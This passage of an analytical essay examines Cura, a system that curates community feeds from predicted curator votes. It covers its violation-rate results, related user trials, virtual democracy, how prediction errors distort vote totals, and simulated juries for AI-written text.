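| Posts shown | 1,500 | about 826 | about 606 |
| Violations shown | 84 | about 29 | about 15 |
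| Acceptable posts held back | 0 | about 619 | about 825 |

Cura reduced the share of violations in the feed as well as the number of posts. The 826 posts it picked included 29 violations, while a random selection of the same size would have included about 46. This was with democratic curation, the simplest setting, which cut the violation rate by 37%. The rate fell by half or more only with the best group of curators or a very strict threshold. When 80% of all eligible members had to support a post, the rate was 2.52%, but so few posts got through that the interval ran from zero to 5.43%. The intervals for democratic curation and the r/LesbianActually curators also overlap a good deal, so the r/LesbianActually curators may not be better.

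Democratic curation held back about 11 acceptable posts for every violation it caught. A community that wants a selective feed may not mind, since many of those posts were probably dull. But it is a very wasteful way to deal with abuse, and a simpler filter might do as well. The researchers could have taken the 826 posts with the highest Reddit scores, or the 826 that a toxicity classifier rated safest, and counted the violations among those. Without an equally selective comparison, it isn't clear how much of the improvement depends on modelling curators.

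These figures also measure only which posts members would have seen, not how Cura would have changed their behavior, because people wrote all 1,500 posts for an ordinary subreddit. He and colleagues hope that members who see better posts will write better ones, but members might equally give up posting when their posts stay backstage. The researchers acknowledge that only a trial in a real community could settle this.

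### Later trials with real users

No such trial of Cura has followed, but two later projects tried related ideas with users. Zhang and colleagues ran Burst as a phone app at Stanford for ten days and studied 36 of its users. Each author chose the team that saw their posts first, and larger channels required more votes before a post could enter. Burst counted only votes that people cast, whereas Cura uses a model to predict votes.

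The trial gives some support to Cura's assumption that members will review posts before the wider community sees them. Of the 36 participants, 27 voted to pass on at least one post, casting 297 such votes in total. About 36% of posts never left the author's team, yet 63% of participants were satisfied with their team's decisions. Several said they felt safer posting when friends decided how far a post would go. Others disliked the work, and one complained that the design was "making me a content moderator of the platform".

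However, the test conditions were unusually favourable. The reviewers were often friends of the author, their phones alerted them to each new post, and some felt a duty to help. A stranger's post in Cura's backstage would have none of these advantages. The participants also all came from one university. No antisocial post spread publicly, so the trial couldn't show whether thresholds keep such posts out.

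The other project gave predictions to Reddit moderators. In *Mind Your Ps and Qs* (2025, revised 2026), Lambert, Mok and colleagues built the Positive Queue, a browser extension that helps moderators find and reward good posts. It labels each post on a five-step scale from "Highly desirable" to "Highly undesirable", based on a model's prediction of how well the community will receive it. Five moderators tried it in one-hour sessions, using copies of posts from subreddits they ran.

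Most of the moderators used the predictions to sort or filter the queue, then made their own decisions after reading the posts and checking the posters' histories. Of the 13 posts they chose to reward, four carried one of the two "undesirable" labels. The labels predicted the whole community's response, not the moderators', so this result doesn't measure Cura's accuracy. If anything, it supports modeling curators separately, as Cura does, since moderators can value quite different posts from the ones their community upvotes. Two moderators wanted to look for posts that the model rated highly but members had ignored, which Cura could also help with.

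The study is too small to show how common any of this is. Lambert and colleagues contacted teams with more than 2,000 moderators to find their five participants, and they did not measure effects on a community. But these moderators treated a prediction as a reason to look at a post, whereas Cura acts on its predictions unless a curator steps in. One moderator also wondered whether moderators should spend time finding good posts at all.

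## Can predicted votes stand in for a community's values?

Cura is a form of virtual democracy, in which a system automates a decision by predicting what each stakeholder would prefer and feeding the predictions into a voting rule. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues proposed this approach in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) for ethical dilemmas, such as what a self-driving car should do in an emergency. They had data from 1.3 million people, too many to consult one by one in a split second, so they merged the individual models into a single model of society's preferences. Cura instead keeps a separate prediction for each curator, as an earlier system for distributing donated food did for each stakeholder.

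412 Food Rescue is a nonprofit whose volunteers collect donated food and deliver it to organisations such as food pantries. Someone must decide which organisation gets each donation, and the most efficient choice may not be the fairest. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues spent a year designing an algorithm for this with donors, recipients, volunteers and staff (*WeBuildAI*, 2019). Each participant compared roughly 100 pairs of possible recipients, using facts such as their distance from the donor (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, 2019). A model of each person's answers could then rank hundreds of recipients for every new donation. The algorithm combined these rankings with the Borda count, which gives a recipient one point for each recipient ranked below it. On past data, the algorithm distributed food more equitably than the human dispatchers without losing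 efficiency.

Cura has a simpler voting rule, which requires approval by a set share of equally weighted curators. The food algorithm compares recipients with one another, so it always has a winner, but Cura checks each post against a fixed threshold and could let through everything or nothing. Cura also acts on the result, whereas the food algorithm only gives the staff a recommendation.

The argument for virtual democracy is that people can judge a wide range of questions but don't have time to vote on all of them. Kahng and colleagues treat a real vote as the ideal and the prediction as a proxy. Compared with leaving the ranking to Reddit's most active voters, Cura can give quieter members some say, and it makes explicit whose judgment counts. According to He and colleagues, a community expresses its values through its choice of curators and the posts those curators upvote. But those values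 shape the feed only if the predicted vote totals resemble the real ones.

### What prediction errors do to a total

Some voting rules are more robust to prediction errors than others. Kahng and colleagues, whose models predicted about 90% of pairwise choices correctly, proved that the Borda count withstands random errors well. If one option leads another by a moderate margin in people's true preferences, the chance that errors reverse their order shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. Rules that rank options by head-to-head majorities lack this protection, and errors can overturn those majorities even when the true margins are large. The proofs don't cover Cura's rule, but its behaviour is easy to calculate.

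Suppose that the model predicts each curator correctly 82% of the time, that it is equally reliable for upvotes and downvotes, and that its errors are independent. The first two assumptions match the results of Cura's main test. If 60 of 100 curators would upvote a post, the model will on average recognise 49.2 of them and wrongly add 7.2 of the other 40, for a total of 56.4. In general:

average predicted support = 0.82 × true support + 0.18 × (1 − true support)

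The last column repeats the calculation for a model that is right only 67% of the time, a plausible accuracy for members with short voting records.

| True support | Predicted, 82% accuracy | Predicted, 67% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30.8% | 39.8% |
| 40% | 43.6% | 46.6% |
| 60% | 56.4% | 53.4% |
| 80% | 69.2% | 60.2% |
| 90% | 75.6% | 63.6% |
| 100% | 82.0% | 67.0% |

On average, prediction errors move each post's total towards 50% but not past it, so the recommended threshold of 50% still works fairly well, at least with a large panel. With 100 curators and 82% accuracy, a post that 60 of them support would pass about 96% of the time. Chance matters much more in a panel of seven, where a post with four true supporters would pass only 64% of the time and a post with three would pass 36% of the time. Small panels therefore depend heavily on curators casting real votes when opinion is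 close.

High thresholds can exclude posts that most curators like, even with large panels. To average 80% predicted support, a post needs about 97% true support. If 90 of 100 curators like a post, it has only about a 15% chance of clearing an 80% threshold. He and colleagues warn that stricter thresholds increase the risk of missing posts that curators want, and this calculation suggests the risk is severe. Low thresholds can admit posts that few curators like. At 25%, a post would need only about 11% true support to pass on average.

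An administrator could compensate by setting the threshold at 69% when aiming for 80% true support. Ranking posts by predicted support would also help, because these errors pull the totals closer together without changing their order on average. Both remedies depend on the model being equally accurate for every post.

The calculation also weakens the claim that democratic curation counts everyone equally. If the model predicts a member's votes with 82% accuracy, that member's support for a post raises the predicted total by an average of 0.64 votes, because the model predicts an upvote with probability 0.82 instead of 0.18. For quiet members, whose votes it predicts with 67% accuracy, the increase is only 0.34. Quiet members therefore have about half as much influence on the total as members whose votes are predicted more accurately, even though each member gets one vote.

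Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because one model makes all the predictions from the same text. If it misinterprets a joke, it will probably mispredict several curators' votes. In the extreme case, its predictions for a post are either all right or all wrong. A post with 80% support would then appear to have 80% support 82% of the time and 20% the rest of the time. The average is still 69.2%, but the post now clears an 80% threshold most of the time. Posts with only 20% support would also clear it 18% of the time, and adding more curators wouldn't reduce these errors.

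Cura probably falls between these cases. Some r/teenagers posts passed an 80% threshold under democratic curation, although many curators had short voting records. If the model's errors had been independent, even a post that every curator liked would have been unlikely to reach 80%, so the errors were probably partly correlated.

### Accurate votes and distorted support

Online consultations face the same problem. On platforms such as Polis and Remesh, people submit propositions and vote on each other's, but nobody has time to read them all. The platforms therefore predict how people would have voted on propositions they never saw, a technique called preference inference. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the predictions preserve the overall pattern of support.

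The researchers used 14 consultations: seven from Polis, three from Remesh and four from the French platform Make.org. The smallest had 2,995 votes on Seattle's minimum wage. The largest, on the future of Europe, had 892,273 votes from 54,421 people in 22 languages, but this was less than 0.4% of the votes those people could have cast. For each consultation, the researchers trained the models on 70% of the votes, used 15% to choose settings and tested on the remaining 15%. They compared six kinds of method.

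| Method | How it predicts a missing vote |
|---|---|
| Collaborative filtering | Uses people with similar voting records, or propositions that attracted similar votes |
| Nearest neighbour | Copies the person's vote on the proposition with the most similar text |
| Factorization machine | Learns a list of numbers for each person and each proposition, then checks how well they match |
| STUMP | Works like a factorization machine but starts from the proposition's text |
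| SBGCL | Applies a neural network to the graph of who voted for and against what |
| Language model | Reads the person's past votes in a prompt |

Cura is closest to STUMP because it combines the text of a post with a learned representation of each user. The researchers ran the language model, Qwen3-8B, on only the three smaller consultations because the largest would have needed about 250 million predictions.

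Besides accuracy, Lequeu and colleagues measured three collective properties. They checked whether each proposition's approval rate after inference was statistically plausible given the votes people had cast. They also measured how much inference changed approval within groups, such as people with the same politics, and whether people who vote alike still clustered together afterward.

Accuracy was only weakly related to these measures. Across models and consultations, differences in accuracy explained 5% of the variation in how often approval rates were plausible (an R² of 0.05), 13% for distortion within political groups and 14% for the stability of voting clusters. SBGCL was the most accurate method overall but ranked fifth or sixth on the collective measures. STUMP offered the best compromise. No method produced plausible approval rates for 95% of propositions in any consultation, and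 the lowest average group distortion was 21.7 percentage points.

An example in the paper shows how a good accuracy score can hide a serious distortion. The model predicts 75% of the held-out votes correctly, yet its predictions cut a proposition's approval from 80% to 40%. If errors were independent and symmetric, 75% accuracy would only reduce 80% approval to 65%. To reach 40%, the model must get at least two in five votes on the proposition wrong, and most of those errors must count supporters as opponents. The overall score can still be 75% if the model does better on other propositions.

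When the researchers gave the models more votes per person, accuracy improved and group distortion fell, but the approval rates did not become more plausible. This suggests that a site like Reddit couldn't rely on larger voting records to correct its totals.

The exact figures are somewhat uncertain. The plausibility test treats the votes on a proposition as a random sample, so it could penalise a model for correctly predicting that the people who didn't vote hold different views. The group distortion figures come from three consultations, two of which had only about six votes per proposition before any were held out. With so few votes, one mistake can change a group's approval a great deal. This noise would increase the measured distortion and weaken its correlation with accuracy. But the main conclusion doesn't depend on those two consultations, since the plausibility results cover all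 14.

The benchmark didn't include Cura, and He and colleagues tested predictions of individual votes but not whether a post's predicted support matched its real support. They could hardly have checked this with their data, because posts in the main test averaged 1.63 votes each. A community that adopted Cura could check it by occasionally asking every curator to vote on the same random sample of posts.

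Predictions can also improve a total when the alternative is a small sample. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, used data from volunteers who compared policies from the two main candidates in Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Fine-tuned language models predicted the volunteers' choices better than the assumption that everyone agreed with all the policies of the candidate on their side. More importantly for Cura, adding predictions to a random sample of the volunteers gave a better estimate of the whole group's preferences than the sample alone. Active Reddit voters aren't a random sample, so it isn't certain that predictions would improve the estimate there too.

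### Simulated juries for AI-written text

Researchers have also used predicted votes to choose between AI-written texts. An early example is *Supernotes* (De, Baxter and colleagues, 2024), which built on Community Notes, X's fact-checking programme. For 91% of the posts with at least one proposed note, no note had enough support from people with differing views to appear. *Supernotes* used GPT-4o-mini to combine the notes proposed for a post into 100 new candidates. A model trained on 2.1 million past ratings then predicted how a jury of randomly chosen raters would judge each candidate, and the Community Notes algorithm scored the candidates from these predictions. The highest-scoring candidate that passed checks for neutral language and valid links became the Supernote.

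In a survey of 42 people, participants preferred the Supernote to the best existing note 75.2% of the time. The survey only included posts where the simulated jury already favoured the Supernote, so the figure might be lower for posts in general. It also reflects both GPT-4o-mini's writing and the jury's choice. A second survey isolated the jury's contribution by comparing Supernotes with randomly selected candidates, and participants preferred the Supernote 61.5% of the time. The simulated jury was therefore useful, but much of the improvement probably came from the rewriting.

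De and colleagues also found a better way to combine predicted ratings. When they used each rater's most likely rating, too many ratings came out as "helpful" and the final scores had an average error of 0.16. Drawing each rating at random according to the predicted probabilities reduced the error to 0.09. Cura uses the first method, and it couldn't simply switch to the second, because random draws work only if the probabilities are realistic, and Cura's weighted training distorts them.

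Later work has extended simulated juries to a language model's answers in general. Developers commonly train language models with a single reward model, which uses everyone's pooled feedback to score answers according to human preferences. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) instead gives each person a separate reward model. The language model proposes several answers, a jury of reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. The reward models share a few underlying scoring functions, so the system only has to learn how much weight each person gives to each function.

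Freedman tested the method on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. Each person gave different weights to six moral concerns, such as equality and authority. Juries of 30 used four voting rules to choose among ten answers to each of three questions, on women's rights, marriage and witchcraft. Juries from a single century chose the same answer under all four rules in seven of nine cases. Juries drawn equally from all three centuries did so for only one of the three questions.

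The voting rule can change the result, as it did when the mixed jury considered whether women should have the same rights as men. Plurality voting and instant-runoff voting most often chose an answer opposing equal rights on religious grounds. The Borda count and Copeland's method, which counts head-to-head wins, most often chose one supporting votes for women because of their wartime service. None of the four rules most often chose the unconditional yes that the 21st-century jury favoured.

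As expected, the results differed between centuries, because Freedman wrote those differences into the simulation. The effect of the voting rule is more informative, but three questions are too few to show how often it would occur. Freedman warns that if developers choose the jury, the questions and the voting rule without public input, the results could look democratically legitimate but be unrepresentative.

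Cura's administrators face a similar choice of rule when their curators disagree, since a like-minded majority can currently decide every post. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) explores rules that aim to share influence fairly over a series of decisions. A feed is also a series of decisions, so if a panel splits four to three, such a rule could let the smaller group decide roughly three of every seven posts. It would still depend on good models of individuals. The study had only 13 comparisons per person from the Moral Machine survey of self-driving-car dilemmas, so it used country-level models as the voters instead.

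People's values also change after a model has learned them. Freedman proposes a jury drawn only from people recruited in the last few rounds of data collection. If the population's values shift by at most δ per round, a jury drawn from ω rounds adds at most (ω − 1)δ/2 of error from outdated views, or 2δ for five rounds. Using fewer rounds keeps the jury current but leaves fewer jurors to represent the population. Cura has a similar trade-off, since it needs a curator's old votes to predict new ones.

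### Votes, values and participation

Even perfect predictions would only reproduce upvotes, which may not express considered values. People upvote things that briefly amuse them, and the Reddit users Glenski and colleagues followed usually voted without opening the post. The food project had a stronger claim to represent people's values because it asked participants directly how to make the decision. Lee and colleagues report that participants felt confident in the resulting models, but also that the way people build their models may influence the beliefs they express.

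Cura could predict other behaviour instead of upvotes, such as moderation decisions, as He et al. note. A community could ask its curators a better question, such as whether a post belongs in the main feed, and train the model on the answers. This would take some of the curators' time and give Cura much less data to start with, but it would largely answer the objection that upvotes are too casual.

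Even if Cura asked better questions, predicting people's answers would not be the same as letting them participate. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?*, which uses school assignment algorithms as its example, argues that collecting individual preferences can even hold back social justice, and that people need more expressive ways to take part. Cura's curators can approve or reject submitted posts, but they cannot use their votes to explain what is missing from the feed or why a popular kind of post is harmful. They also cannot persuade one another through a prediction, because it only extends the opinions they already had.

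Ordinary members have even less control. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) reviewed 80 research papers on participatory AI and found that most projects asked people about narrow details without giving them power over the main decisions. Cura has the same problem if an administrator alone picks the curators and sets the thresholds, because everyone else's votes are then used only to predict what the curators want. Lequeu and colleagues insist that inferring preferences can only complement real participation.

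The best reply is that Cura's predictions are provisional, since a curator who disagrees with one can replace it with a real vote. Nobody can discuss each of several hundred posts a day, and mistakes about single posts are usually easy to reverse. Members could spend their limited time debating the community's purpose and choosing its curators, and leave routine posts to the model.

This is a good defence of using predictions for routine posts, provided that members actually make those larger decisions and curators check the backstage as well as the main feed. If curators don't check the backstage, nobody will correct the model when it wrongly holds back a post. The defence is weaker for a language model that answers people directly, because the user sees the answer before any of the real people represented by the simulated jury can object.
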